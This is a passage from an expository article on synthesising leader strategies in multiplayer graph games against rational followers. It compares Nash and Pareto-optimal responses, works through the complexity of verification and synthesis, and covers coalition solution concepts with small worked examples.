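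Let p be the sum of the numbers that the leader adds to its own cost, and q the sum of the rest, so that p + q = T. Entering the corridor costs the follower nT − q, so entering is a best response only if q is at least T/2. The leader's cost there is p, which breaks the bound only if p is at least T/2. Both conditions hold only if p and q are equal. The machine therefore fails verification exactly when the list has an equal split, so a fast verification method could also be used to quickly determine whether a list can be split evenly.

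### What the followers have to know about one another

Each follower in a Nash response has to know the leader's strategy and correctly anticipate the other followers' strategies, including their plans for histories that never occur. In the threat game, A goes to L because it expects B to move to b. The token never reaches u, so even if this play were repeated many times, A would not find out whether its belief about B was mistaken.

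The designer cannot predict how A and B will respond from their goals alone. The threat game has two Nash responses for the same targets and weights, and the definition does not determine which one A and B will settle on. A convention or shared history might lead them to one of the two, but the designer would then need to know about it too.

Followers with mismatched expectations can produce a play that is not a Nash outcome. Change the threat game so that L is also a target for the leader, at a cost of 2. The Nash outcomes are still L and a, which cost the leader 2 and 1, so the leader's strategy passes verification for a bound of 2. But suppose A expects B to choose a and moves to u, while B is a program that carries out its plan to choose b. Each follower is using a strategy from one of the two Nash responses, but together they take the token to b, and the leader never reaches a target.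 This seems to me the weakest point of the guarantee in practice, because it covers followers who have already coordinated their expectations, and separate, selfish agents may have had no opportunity to do so.

A leader can sometimes choose a strategy that makes its followers less dependent on guessing. Bruyère and colleagues give an example in which every edge costs each player 1. Play starts at v₀, where follower 1 chooses between v₁ and v₂. At v₁ the leader chooses between v₂ and v₃, and at v₂ follower 2 chooses between v₄ and v₅. Vertices v₃, v₄ and v₅ have only self-loops. The leader wants to reach v₃ or v₄, follower 1 wants v₃ or v₅, and follower 2 wants v₁ or v₄.

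If the leader announces that it will go from v₁ to v₂, follower 1 has to predict what follower 2 will do at v₂, which may depend on the route the token took. If the token came through v₁, it has already visited follower 2's target, so follower 2 no longer cares where it goes next. In one Nash response, follower 2 sends the token to v₅, and the leader never reaches its target. If the leader announces that it will go from v₁ to v₃, follower 1 can reach its target through v₁ at a cost of 2, whatever follower 2 does, and no other route costs less. The only Nash outcome then costs the leader 2.

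The same example shows that followers are indifferent to everyone else's costs. A follower that has reached its goal, or that has two options of equal cost, may do whatever is worst for the leader, and the leader's guarantee has to allow for it. In the looping game, this is enough to prevent the leader from guaranteeing any finite bound. If looping cost the follower even 1, it would leave at once. A designer who sets a follower's weight to 0 for convenience may therefore get a very different answer than one who sets it to a small positive number.

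Finally, each follower considers only changes it can make alone. When the threat game ends at L, A's cost is 2 and B's is 3. Both costs would be 1 if the token went to a, but that requires A to move to u and B to give up its threat. Neither follower gains by changing alone, so the bad outcome is stable only as long as A and B cannot make an agreement.

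## An environment that acts as one agent: Pareto-optimal responses

Suppose A and B in the threat game are two robots of one company, and a single dispatcher controls both. Since a is better than L for each robot, the dispatcher sends the token to a, and the leader therefore reaches its target too. B no longer threatens to move to b, because the dispatcher has no reason to threaten its own robots.

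Many environments are more like the dispatcher than like two strangers. One person may want a device both to respond quickly and to save battery, and the departments of a firm can agree on a compromise before anyone moves. In *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (full version)*, Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2021) proposed modelling such an environment as a single follower with several goals. Unlike Nash responses, this model allows components to cooperate and requires no assumption about what they believe about one another, because one agent makes all the environment's moves.

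### Comparing several costs at once

The environment now owns every vertex that does not belong to the leader. It has targets T₁ to Tₜ, each with its own weight function, so a play π costs it a vector:

cost_env(π) = (cost₁(π), …, costₜ(π)).

A vector p dominates a vector q if pᵢ ≤ qᵢ for every i and pᵢ < qᵢ for at least one i. For example, (3, 1) dominates both (3, 2) and (∞, 1). Neither (2, ∞) nor (3, 1) dominates the other.

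For a leader strategy σ₀, let C(σ₀) be the set of cost vectors of consistent plays that no other such vector dominates. A Pareto-optimal response is a consistent play whose vector is in C(σ₀), and R(σ₀) is now the set of these plays. If two of these plays have the same vector, the environment is indifferent between them, so the leader has to meet its bound on both.

With nonnegative integer weights, at least one response always exists. If a consistent play is not Pareto-optimal, another consistent play dominates it, and we can switch to that one. Repeating this never raises any cost, and each cost can fall only finitely often, so the process ends at a Pareto-optimal play. Every consistent play is therefore either a response or dominated by one.

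The definition does not depend on how the environment weighs its goals against each other. If the environment minimises a weighted sum of its costs, with positive weights and a finite minimum, it picks a Pareto-optimal play whatever the weights are. The leader's guarantee therefore suits a designer who knows what the environment wants but not how much each goal matters to it. But the guarantee must also cover very lopsided preferences, such as giving up one target altogether to reach another a single step sooner.

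### Offering the environment something better

Bruyère and colleagues give an example with three environment goals. Every edge has weight 0, so every cost is either 0 or infinite. Play begins at v₀, where the environment moves to v₁ or v₂. From v₂, it moves to v₃ or v₄. From v₃, the leader moves to v₅ or v₇. From v₅, the environment moves to v₆ or back to v₃. Once play reaches v₁, v₄, v₆ or v₇, it stays there.

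| Where the play ends | Costs to the environment | Does the leader reach its target? |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | (∞, ∞, 0) | no |
| v₄ | (0, ∞, ∞) | no |
| v₆ | (∞, 0, 0) | yes |
| v₇ | (0, 0, ∞) | yes |
| Back and forth between v₃ and v₅ | (∞, 0, ∞) | no |

The leader cannot block v₁ or v₄, because the environment can reach them without passing through a leader vertex. The leader can only influence whether going there is rational for the environment.

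- If the leader always moves to v₅, the play to v₆ dominates the play to v₁ and the endless one, but nothing dominates the play to v₄. C(σ₀) is {(0, ∞, ∞), (∞, 0, 0)}, and the leader may never arrive.
- If the leader always moves to v₇, the play to v₇ dominates the play to v₄, but nothing dominates the play to v₁. C(σ₀) is {(∞, ∞, 0), (0, 0, ∞)}, and again the leader may never arrive.
- If the leader moves to v₅ the first time and to v₇ the second time, the environment can choose between v₆ and v₇. Together they dominate both bad plays, so C(σ₀) is {(∞, 0, 0), (0, 0, ∞)} and the leader reaches its target in every response.

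The leader can leave bad plays possible as long as, for each one, it also makes available a play that is better for the environment. Against a hostile environment, it would have to rule the bad plays out. In this example, no single alternative is enough, so the leader must provide two, which requires memory.

### Why finding the right offers is hard

Choosing offers so that they jointly outdo every bad play is a covering problem. In the set cover problem, which is NP-complete, we are given elements and subsets of them, and we must decide whether some k of the subsets together contain every element. With elements 1, 2 and 3 and subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the answer is yes for k = 2 and no for k = 1.

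Bruyère and colleagues turn it into a game on a tree, with loops only at the leaves. The environment has one goal for each element and one extra goal. It first chooses between two sides of the tree:

- On the left there is one leaf for each element. The leaf achieves that element's goal and nothing else, and the leader never reaches its target.
- On the right, the token first passes a vertex that is both the leader's target and the target of the extra goal. The environment then enters one of k branches. In each branch the leader picks a subset, and the leaf achieves the goals of all the elements in it.

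A leaf on the left is dominated exactly when, in at least one branch, the leader has picked a subset containing the leaf's element. The leader therefore has a suitable strategy exactly when k subsets cover all the elements. Synthesis on trees is also in NP. Each vertex has only one history, so a strategy is a single move for each leader vertex, and a depth-first search can collect the vectors at the leaves and check them.

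On general graphs, different paths can lead to the same vertex, and the leader may act differently after each of them. A strategy can therefore contain a separate decision for each of k paths, even though a graph with k paths can be built with a number of vertices that grows only with the number of binary digits of k. For k = 11, which is 8 + 2 + 1, the construction joins three parts that provide 8, 2 and 1 paths. The part with 8 paths needs only three successive two-way choices.

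In the corresponding covering problem, logical formulas describe the elements and subsets instead of listing them. Each element is a truth assignment to the variables X that satisfies one formula. After each path, the leader assigns values to further variables Y, and a second formula determines which elements this choice covers. For each variable in X, the environment has one goal that the variable is true and another that it is false, so a play can dominate another only if both assign the same values to X. Bruyère and colleagues show that this succinct version of set cover is NEXPTIME-complete, which makes Pareto synthesis NEXPTIME-hard. No scheme of short, quickly checkable certificates can therefore work for every instance, because NEXPTIME is known to be larger than NP.

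### Why guessing a strategy is enough

To prove the matching upper bound, Bruyère and colleagues show that if the leader has a suitable strategy, it has one that a Mealy machine of exponential size can implement. They start from a suitable strategy σ₀, which may need infinite memory, and simplify it in two steps.

For each vector in C(σ₀), we pick one consistent play and call it the witness for that vector. With t yes-or-no goals, there are at most 2ᵗ witnesses, and the leader reaches its target on all of them. The witnesses form a tree that branches wherever two of them diverge.

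The first step replaces the leader's strategy after the environment leaves the tree. From then on, the leader only has to ensure that the play either reaches the leader's target or ends with a vector that some witness dominates. This is a zero-sum game, and the leader can win it because σ₀ already does. A winning strategy only has to depend on the current vertex and the targets reached so far, so exponentially many replacements are enough, each with at most exponential memory. Unlike the punishments in a Nash response, these replacements don't have to hurt any player as much as possible.

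The second step shortens the witnesses. The only relevant events along a witness are the token reaching a new target and another witness branching off. If the token visits the same vertex twice in the stretch between two such events, the leader can cut out the cycle by acting after the first visit as it did after the second. Each stretch then has at most as many vertices as the arena. The number of stretches in a witness is at most t + 2 times the number of witnesses in the tree, and after its last event a witness can repeat a cycle forever. The tree therefore has exponential size.

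An algorithm can now guess such a machine and check it. It builds the product of the arena and the machine, goes through the possible vectors from best to worst, and keeps those that some play attains and no other attainable vector dominates. It then removes the leader's target from the product and checks whether any of these vectors is still attainable. If one is, the leader can miss its target in a rational response, so the algorithm rejects the machine. Guessing and checking take exponential time, so the problem is in NEXPTIME. Searching machines of this size is enough, because a suitable one exists whenever the leader has a suitable strategy.

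Bruyère, Fievet and colleagues (2022) prove in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)* that the problem becomes NP-complete when every player wants to visit some set infinitely often. For safety goals, where a player wants to stay inside a given set, it remains NEXPTIME-complete.

### A faster method when the environment has few goals

In practice the environment may have only two or three goals on a large graph. Bruyère and colleagues prove that synthesis is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of goals t, which means the running time is a polynomial in the number of vertices multiplied by a factor that depends only on t.

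Their algorithm turns the question into a zero-sum game between two new players. Prover tries to show that a suitable leader strategy exists, and Challenger tries to refute this. A preliminary step gives every vertex at most two outgoing edges. The game then goes as follows:

1. Prover announces a set P of vectors, none of which dominates another, and promises that P will be C(σ₀).
2. At a leader vertex, Prover chooses the next move.
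3. At an environment vertex, Prover divides the promised vectors that are still to come between the two edges, and Challenger picks an edge.
4. If a single promised vector is left, Prover wins if the play attains that vector and the leader reaches its target. If none is left, Prover wins if some vector in P dominates the play's vector, or if the play's vector is in P and the leader reaches its target.

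In the example with vertices v₀ to v₇, Prover promises (∞, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ∞). At v₀ it assigns both to the edge to v₂, and at v₂ it assigns both to the edge to v₃. If Challenger goes to v₁ or v₄ instead, Prover wins, because a promised vector dominates the result. At v₃, Prover moves to v₅, where it assigns (∞, 0, 0) to the edge to v₆ and (0, 0, ∞) to the edge back to v₃. If the token returns to v₃, only (0, 0, ∞) remains, so Prover moves to v₇. The list of outstanding promises is the memory that distinguishes the first visit to v₃ from the second.

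Prover can win exactly when the leader has a suitable strategy. The game can be solved in time quadratic in its size, but that size can be very large. The general bound is about 270 million positions per arena vertex for three goals and about 9 quadrillion for four. This bound is loose because it counts all sets of vectors, and for three goals only 20 of the 256 sets contain no vector that dominates another. Still, the growth in t is doubly exponential, so this algorithm does not give the NEXPTIME bound. The guessing algorithm cannot replace it, because guessing takes time exponential in the number of vertices.

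### When the environment also cares about cost

With yes-or-no goals, the leader can influence only which targets the environment can reach, but with costs it can also influence how soon. *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis with Quantitative Reachability Objectives* (Brihaye, Bruyère and Reghem, 2023) gives an example with three environment goals and a leader bound of 5, in which the leader benefits from wasting time. On one side of the arena, the environment can attain the costs (4, ∞, 7), and the leader reaches its target within its bound. On the other side, the token passes a leader vertex with a loop of weight 1, and then the environment chooses between an ending X, where the leader never reaches its target, and an ending Y, where it does.

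| Ending | Costs if the leader moves on at once | Costs if the leader loops once | Does the leader meet the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First side | (4, ∞, 7) | (4, ∞, 7) | yes |
| X | (3, ∞, ∞) | (4, ∞, ∞) | no |
| Y | (∞, 3, ∞) | (∞, 4, ∞) | yes |

If the leader moves on immediately, nothing dominates X. If it loops once, (4, ∞, 7) dominates X, and only good responses remain. The leader's cost at Y rises from 3 to 4, which is still within the bound.

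On the first side, the leader also cannot prevent an ending in which it never reaches its target. The environment reaches its first and third targets there too, but it reaches the third later than in (4, ∞, 7), so it has a reason to avoid that ending. In the yes-or-no version of this game, the environment cares only about which targets it reaches, so it is indifferent between the two endings and the leader has no suitable strategy.

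Costs also complicate the proof. There are only 2ᵗ vectors of yes-or-no results, but infinitely many cost vectors, and a suitable strategy might rely on enormous ones. Brihaye and colleagues rule this out when all players share one weight function. If the leader has a suitable strategy, it has one for which every finite entry in C(σ₀) is at most

2^(O(t²)) · (nW)^(O(t)) · (c + 3),

where n is the number of vertices and W is the largest weight. This number is at most exponential in the size of the input.

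The proof first replaces each edge of weight w ≥ 2 by w edges of weight 1, so that a path of large weight also has many edges. Suppose the environment has one goal and reaches it at a cost above c + n, where n now includes the new vertices. The leader must have reached its own goal by the time the total weight is c. More than n steps then remain before the environment reaches its goal, so the token repeats a vertex. The leader can remove this cycle, which lowers the environment's cost without changing the leader's. Repeating this brings the environment's cost down to at most c + n.

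The proof for several goals uses induction on the number of goals. Once the play has reached the leader's goal and at least one of the environment's goals, the rest of the play belongs to a game with fewer goals, so the remaining finite costs cannot be much larger than the smallest one. The proof must still bound that smallest cost.

Suppose it were very large on some witness. Any long stretch of the witness tree without a branch would contain a cycle that the leader could remove, so other witnesses must branch off often, and some of them must reach a target soon. Following the long witness therefore gives a sequence of vectors from C(σ₀) in which every finite entry of one vector is smaller than every entry of the next. There are only 2ᵗ ways to choose which entries are infinite, so among 2ᵗ + 1 vectors in the sequence, two must have infinite entries in the same places. The earlier one then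 dominates the later one, which is impossible because no vector in C(σ₀) dominates another.

With this bound, the argument for yes-or-no goals carries over. The leader's machine again needs only exponential memory, and an algorithm can guess the machine and compute the environment's vectors with counters that stop at an exponential limit. Synthesis with a shared weight function is therefore in NEXPTIME. It is also NEXPTIME-hard, because the yes-or-no problem is the special case where every weight and the cost bound are 0.

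### Separate weights for separate goals

The proof needs the shared weight function because the leader cannot safely remove every cycle. Removing the loop in the last example turns (4, ∞, ∞) back into (3, ∞, ∞), which makes X rational again. Before the leader arrives, it may remove only cycles of weight 0. This restriction is harmless when the weights are shared, because the total weight up to the leader's arrival is at most c, so the leader cannot delay the environment by more than c before arriving.

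If the leader's cost is in seconds and the environment's is in units of energy, a loop might add 0 to the leader's cost and 1 to the environment's. The leader could then go round the loop any number of times to make a bad play unattractive to the environment. Brihaye and colleagues see no way to bound how many rounds the leader might need, so they cannot bound the size of the machine to guess.

The problem remains NEXPTIME-hard with separate weights, because a shared weight function is a special case. In the corrected version of *As Soon as Possible but Rationally*, Bruyère and colleagues leave open whether the problem with separate weights is in NEXPTIME. They show that it is NP-complete when the environment has a single goal, in which case Pareto-optimal and Nash responses coincide.

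### Checking a given strategy

Verification is easier than synthesis and remains so with separate weights. In the product of the arena and the leader's machine, all the choices belong to the environment. A counterexample is a play that costs the leader more than c and that no other play dominates. Bruyère and colleagues search for one in two stages:

1. Guess a bad play, again through a short certificate that Parikh automata can check.
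2. Check that no play in the product dominates its vector p.

With Nash responses, a quick comparison with coalition values replaced the second stage. With Pareto-optimal responses, the alternative is a complete play that does well on all goals at once, and finding one is NP-complete even when a single player makes every move. To see why, suppose the player's path sets each variable of a logical formula to true or false in turn, and each clause has its own target containing the literals that satisfy it. The path then reaches every target exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula.

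A dominating play has a short certificate, since cutting out cycles only lowers costs. The strategy passes exactly when, for every bad play, there is an alternative that dominates it. This condition has the "for every x there is a y" form that defines Π₂ᴾ, and Bruyère and colleagues prove that verification is Π₂ᴾ-complete.

The hardness proof uses a formula with two groups of variables, X and Y. On one side of the arena, the environment assigns values to X and automatically achieves all the clause goals, but the leader misses its target. On the other side, the environment visits the leader's target and achieves one additional goal. It then assigns values to both X and Y, and achieves only the goals of the clauses that these values satisfy. A play on the first side is dominated exactly when some choice of Y, together with the same values for X, makes the formula true. The leader's strategy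 therefore passes if and only if every assignment to X that can occur has such an assignment to Y.

Verification becomes PSPACE-complete if the machine leaves some of the leader's moves open and every strategy it allows must meet the bound. Open moves matter even at vertices that a play violating the bound never visits, because they determine which other outcomes the environment could have obtained. In the example with v₀ to v₇, a machine that allows both moves at v₃ allows the good two-step strategy, but also the strategy that always moves to v₅. The machine fails because going to v₄ is rational for the environment under the second strategy.

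Finding such a failure means determining whether the leader can respond to every deviation from the bad play so that the resulting play never dominates it. The leader and the environment take turns, much as the quantifiers "there is" and "for every" alternate in a logical formula. Bruyère and colleagues use this parallel to prove PSPACE-hardness even when all weights are 0.

Their algorithm explores the continuations one branch at a time and keeps only the current branch and its running costs in memory. It can stop a branch when the token returns to a vertex and no further comparison with p has been settled since the last visit, because another round can only raise the environment's costs and make domination harder. This keeps every branch polynomially long. The bad play may be exponentially long, but the algorithm can generate it one vertex at a time and discard the earlier part. Much the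 same method, with the inequality on the leader's cost reversed, solves cooperative Pareto synthesis, which is also PSPACE-complete.

### Who bears the loss

Domination depends only on the costs of whole plays, not on who owns the vertices along them. This suits the dispatcher, whose company bears the costs of both robots and may reasonably delay one to speed up the other. It is less convincing for a team of separate agents.

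The earlier example in which follower 1 moves first and follower 2 owns v₂ shows the difficulty. If the leader announces that it will go from v₁ to v₂, four plays are possible.

| Play | Follower 1 | Follower 2 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ → v₂ → v₅ | 2 | ∞ | ∞ |
| v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₅ | 3 | 1 | ∞ |
| v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₄ | ∞ | 1 | 3 |
| v₀ → v₂ → v₄ | ∞ | 2 | 2 |

The vector (3, 1) dominates the last two, so the Pareto-optimal responses are the plays with vectors (2, ∞) and (3, 1). On the play with vector (2, ∞), follower 2 could move from v₂ to its target at v₄, but it moves to v₅ instead and never reaches the target. This saves follower 1 only one step compared with the play with vector (3, 1).

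A single agent with two goals might make that choice. An independent follower 2 would refuse unless follower 1 could compensate it for the loss, and cost vectors include no such compensation. Agents negotiating a compromise would normally expect to do at least as well as they could without one. The definition doesn't require this, so the leader's guarantee has to cover sacrifices that no real negotiation would produce. A designer may therefore reject a strategy that would have worked with the actual team.

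Announcing the move from v₁ to v₃, which worked against Nash responses, also avoids this problem. The play to v₃ has the vector (2, 1), which dominates the alternatives (2, ∞) and (∞, 2), so neither follower has to give anything up.

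## How Nash and Pareto responses lead to different outcomes

In a Nash response, followers may anticipate one another's plans, but they never change plans together. An environment that picks a Pareto-optimal play acts as a single agent. To choose between the two models, a designer has to know whether the members of the environment can coordinate. The answer affects which plays the leader has to allow for, and sometimes whether its strategy meets the cost bound.

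### The same plays under both definitions

Bruyère and colleagues compare the two definitions on the arena with vertices v₀ to v₅. Follower 1 moves first and wants to reach v₃ or v₅, while follower 2 owns v₂ and wants to reach v₁ or v₄. If the leader announces that it will go from v₁ to v₂, the two definitions classify the four possible plays differently.

| Play | Follower 1 | Follower 2 | Leader | Nash outcome? | Pareto-optimal? |
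|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ → v₂ → v₅ | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | no | yes |
| v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₅ | 3 | 1 | ∞ | yes | yes |
| v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₄ | ∞ | 1 | 3 | yes | no |
| v₀ → v₂ → v₄ | ∞ | 2 | 2 | yes | no |

For the Nash column, follower 2 needs a plan for two histories, because the token can reach v₂ directly or through v₁.

- On v₀ → v₂ → v₅, follower 2 could move to v₄ instead and lower its cost from infinity to 2, so this is not a Nash outcome.
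- The play v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₅ is a Nash outcome if follower 2 plans to move to v₅ when the token comes through v₁ and to v₄ when it comes directly. Follower 2 has already reached its target at v₁. If follower 1 went directly to v₂, its cost would rise from 3 to infinity.
- Both plays that end at v₄ are Nash outcomes if follower 2 plans to move to v₄ in either case. Follower 1 then never arrives, whichever way it goes, and follower 2 cannot lower its own cost.

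The vector (3, 1) dominates both plays that end at v₄, but the followers miss the better play for different reasons. On v₀ → v₂ → v₄, they fail to coordinate, because reaching v₅ through v₁ would require follower 1 to change its move and follower 2 its plan, and neither gains by changing alone. On v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₄, follower 2 could save follower 1 from an infinite cost by moving to v₅. However, follower 2 is indifferent because it has already reached its own target, so better communication would not necessarily change its move.

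If the leader announces the move from v₁ to v₂, it cannot guarantee any finite cost bound under either definition, because it never reaches its target on the play v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₅. The two definitions give different results if the leader needs only one favourable response. The play v₀ → v₂ → v₄ is a Nash outcome that costs the leader 2, but the leader does not reach its target on either Pareto-optimal play.

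If the leader announces the move from v₁ to v₃ instead, the play to v₃ gives both followers their lowest possible costs and is the only Nash outcome and the only Pareto-optimal play. The leader therefore secures a cost of 2 under either definition. Hostile followers could send the token from v₀ through v₂ to v₅, where the leader has no move, so no strategy guarantees a finite cost against them.

### A game with opposite verdicts

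A guarantee under one definition does not imply a guarantee under the other, as a small trust game invented for illustration proves. The leader has no choices. Follower A can stop or pass the token to follower B at no cost, and B then either shares or takes. All three endings are targets for both followers.

| Ending | Cost to A | Cost to B | Nash outcome? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
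| Stop | 2 | 2 | yes | no |
| Share | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| Take | 3 | 0 | no | yes |

There are four combinations of strategies to check:

- A stops and B plans to take. If A continued, its cost would rise from 2 to 3. B's cost stays at 2 whatever it plans, because the token never reaches it. This is a Nash response.
- A stops and B plans to share. A would save 1 by continuing.
- A continues and B shares. B would save 1 by taking.
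- A continues and B takes. A would save 1 by stopping.

Stopping is therefore the only Nash outcome, but it is not Pareto-optimal, because (1, 1) dominates (2, 2). Sharing and taking are both Pareto-optimal, because no outcome dominates (1, 1) or (3, 0).

Suppose that all the leader's weights are 0 and its only target is the stop ending. The leader then meets every bound against Nash responses but never reaches its target in a Pareto-optimal response. If its targets are instead the share and take endings, it meets every bound against Pareto-optimal responses but never reaches a target in the Nash response. The leader has only one strategy, so these results also answer the synthesis problem.

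In the threat game, the followers ended up at L because of a plan that B would have had no reason to carry out. Here, however, taking minimizes B's cost once it has the token, so A is right to be wary.

### When the two definitions coincide

With one follower and one target, the definitions agree for every leader strategy σ₀. Every follower strategy produces a play consistent with σ₀, and the follower can produce any consistent play by choosing its moves along that play. It therefore has no profitable deviation from a play exactly when no other consistent play costs it less. Under the Pareto definition, the cost vector has a single entry, so one play dominates another exactly when it costs less. Under both definitions, then, R(σ₀) is the set of consistent plays with the lowest cost to the follower. A lowest cost exists because costs are nonnegative integers or infinity. Verification and both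 forms of synthesis therefore have the same answers under either definition.

A similar argument works for several followers if each follower i can guarantee mᵢ, its lowest cost on any consistent play, whatever the other followers do. If they all play strategies that guarantee these costs, the resulting play has the vector (m₁, …, mₜ), which dominates every other vector. No Nash response can cost follower i more than mᵢ, because the follower could switch to a strategy that guarantees mᵢ. If every follower already has its lowest cost, none can gain by deviating. Both definitions therefore select exactly the plays with this vector.

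Followers who share a goal can still fail to achieve it in a Nash equilibrium. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which two players simultaneously set their own variables to true or false in each round. Both players want both variables to be true in every round. If both always choose false, neither can achieve the goal by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. A single agent controlling both variables would set them to true.

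### How the leader excludes a bad play

The leader often cannot block a play on which it misses its cost bound, so it has to make that play irrational for the environment. How it can do this depends on whether rationality is defined by Nash or Pareto responses.

Against Nash responses, some follower must have a deviation from the bad play that is profitable whatever the other followers have planned, since they may have planned to punish it. The deviation can leave those followers much worse off. Against Pareto-optimal responses, another play must dominate the bad one. This play may differ from the bad one in the moves of several followers, but it must not raise the cost of any goal.

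Suppose the leader wants to rule out stopping in the trust game. Under the Pareto definition, it doesn't need to do anything, because sharing already dominates stopping. Under the Nash definition, it has to make continuing worthwhile for A even if B takes.

Suppose the leader owns a vertex on the way to the take ending and can choose either the old route or a new one that lowers A's cost there from 3 to 1. If the leader announces the new route, taking gives the followers costs of (1, 0). A's cost is then 1 if it continues, whatever B does, and 2 if it stops, so stopping is no longer a Nash outcome. B still prefers taking to sharing, so taking is the only Nash outcome. Taking is also the only Pareto-optimal ending, because (1, 0) dominates both (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the two definitions now agree.

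If the new route lowered A's cost only to 2, stopping would remain a Nash outcome, because A would be indifferent between stopping and continuing and having B take.

In the original game, Nash followers already avoid the take ending, because A prefers to stop. To rule it out against a Pareto-optimal environment, the leader would have to offer another ending that also costs B 0 and costs A less than 3. An ending that is better for A but costs B even 1 would not be enough.

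### Followers who can make agreements

Many environments fall between a set of players who cannot coordinate and a single agent. Game theorists have several solution concepts for players who keep their own goals but can act in groups.

Strong Nash equilibrium extends the Nash condition from individuals to coalitions. According to *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026), Robert Aumann introduced it in 1959. The followers are in a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of them can strictly lower every member's cost by changing strategies together while everyone else's strategies stay fixed.

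In the threat game, the bad response that ends at L is not a strong Nash response, because A and B both gain by switching together to a. The response that ends at a is strong, since neither can do better. The leader's cost is therefore 1 in every strong Nash response.

Bruyère and colleagues point out that a leader strategy that meets the bound against all Nash responses also meets it against all strong Nash responses, because every strong Nash response is a Nash response. But this guarantee is vacuous when no strong Nash response exists, as in the trust game. Stopping is the only Nash outcome there, and A and B would both gain by switching together to sharing.

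Joint deviations are becoming a practical concern in traffic. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated 15 vehicles choosing between two routes, 10 of them autonomous vehicles that could communicate. When every vehicle took the same route, none could arrive sooner by switching alone, but three of the autonomous vehicles could all arrive sooner by switching together, because a traffic light adapted to demand. Their switch lengthened the other vehicles' journeys. Human drivers have no practical way to form such groups, so the ordinary Nash condition was enough for them.

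A weakness of strong Nash equilibrium is that it assumes everyone outside the deviating group carries on as before. In the simulation, others wanted to follow the three vehicles after they had switched. Gutierrez and colleagues consider it implausible that agents who can cooperate would not react, so they instead use the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group can deviate and make every member strictly better off whatever the players outside the group do.

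In the trust game, the only ending in the core is sharing:

- A and B would both prefer to share than to stop, so together they can reject the stop ending.
- A can reject the take ending alone, because stopping lowers its cost from 3 to 2 whatever B does.
- Neither follower can secure a cost below 2 alone, and no ending costs both of them less than 1, so nobody can reject sharing.

This outcome depends on a binding agreement, because once A has passed the token, B would save 1 by breaking its promise to share. Gutierrez and colleagues assume that a mechanism outside the model, such as a contract, enforces agreements.

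If followers can talk but cannot make binding agreements, coalition-proof Nash equilibrium is a better fit. It counts an agreement as a reason to deviate only if the parties would keep it. With two followers, this means a Nash response such that no other Nash response is better for both. In the threat game, talking is enough, because B wants to go to a anyway once the token is at u. In the trust game, talking changes nothing, because without enforcement nothing makes B keep its promise.

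| Definition | Endings in the threat game | Endings in the trust game |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | L and a | stop |
| Coalition-proof Nash | a | stop |
| Strong Nash | a | none |
| Core | a | share |
| Pareto-optimal | a | share and take |

In the example with v₀ to v₅, when the leader goes from v₁ to v₂, the core also excludes v₀ → v₂ → v₅, the play on which follower 2 sacrifices its own interest, because follower 2 can secure a cost of 2 alone by moving to v₄ whenever the token comes directly to v₂. However, v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₄ is in the core although (3, 1) dominates its vector. Follower 1 needs follower 2's help to do better, and follower 2 cannot gain by helping, so they do not form a group in which both are strictly better off. For the same reason, the play is also the outcome of a strong Nash response.

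*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (2025) combines the ideas in another way, by keeping only the Nash equilibria that are also Pareto-optimal. This leaves v₀ → v₁ → v₂ → v₅ in the example with v₀ to v₅, and no equilibria in the trust game.

### Matching the definition to the environment

The Pareto definition suits an environment with one decision-maker who bears all the costs, such as the dispatcher with two robots. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) applies it more broadly. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has to cross an intersection, and its environment consists of two other cars and the traffic-light controller. The environment's goals include that each light eventually turns green and that the cars cross without accidents.

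The Pareto model treats the drivers and the traffic system as one agent. They are separate agents, but this matters little when all their goals can be achieved together. A play that achieves every goal dominates any play that does not, so the Pareto-optimal plays are exactly those that achieve every goal. When the goals conflict, the model becomes doubtful because it allows one car to wait forever so that others can cross, and that car's driver is unlikely to agree to this.

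Even agents who can negotiate may not reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. Lee, Abate and Wooldridge (2025) note in *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* that talks before a game help when there is a single Pareto-optimal payoff but can end in deadlock when there are several. In the example with v₀ to v₅, the leader's announcement determines which case applies. The followers have two Pareto-optimal vectors, (2, ∞) and (3, 1), if the leader announces the move from v₁ to v₂, but only one, (2, 1), if it announces the move from v₁ to v₃.

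*Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (Brice, Raskin and colleagues, 2024) studies protocols for exchanging items, in which participants may form alliances to cheat someone else and may harm others whenever they lose nothing by doing so. Suppose that Alice, Bob and Charlie exchange items repeatedly, and Charlie passes items between Alice and Bob. Charlie could help Alice keep Bob's item without sending her own. If the protocol then requires Bob to stop trading with both of them, Charlie loses future exchanges and gains nothing from the fraud, so he has a reason to refuse. Brice and colleagues call a protocol safe if no alliance can harm an outsider without also harming one of its own members, and they call the corresponding solution a strong secure equilibrium. An ordinary Nash check would not detect the alliance, and a Pareto check would treat the victim and the cheats as one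 agent.

Real environments can also combine both kinds of behavior. On a road shared by one company's fleet and many human drivers, only the fleet's vehicles can coordinate, so neither the Nash nor the Pareto definition describes the whole environment.

A designer who does not know whether the followers can coordinate can require the bound under both definitions, which the leader achieves by going from v₁ to v₃. The bound then holds against separate followers and against a single agent, but not necessarily against followers with enforceable contracts. For example, let B choose between two ways of sharing in the trust game, and add a third follower, C, that owns no vertex. C's cost is 1 if B shares in the first way and 2 in every other ending. The second way of sharing is not a Nash outcome, because B would rather take, and not Pareto-optimal, because the first way is better for C and no worse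 for A and B. But it is in the core, because A and B gain nothing by switching to the first way and C cannot force them to. If the leader misses its target only in this ending, its strategy meets the bound under both definitions but can still fail against followers who make binding agreements.

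## Which rational response the leader must expect

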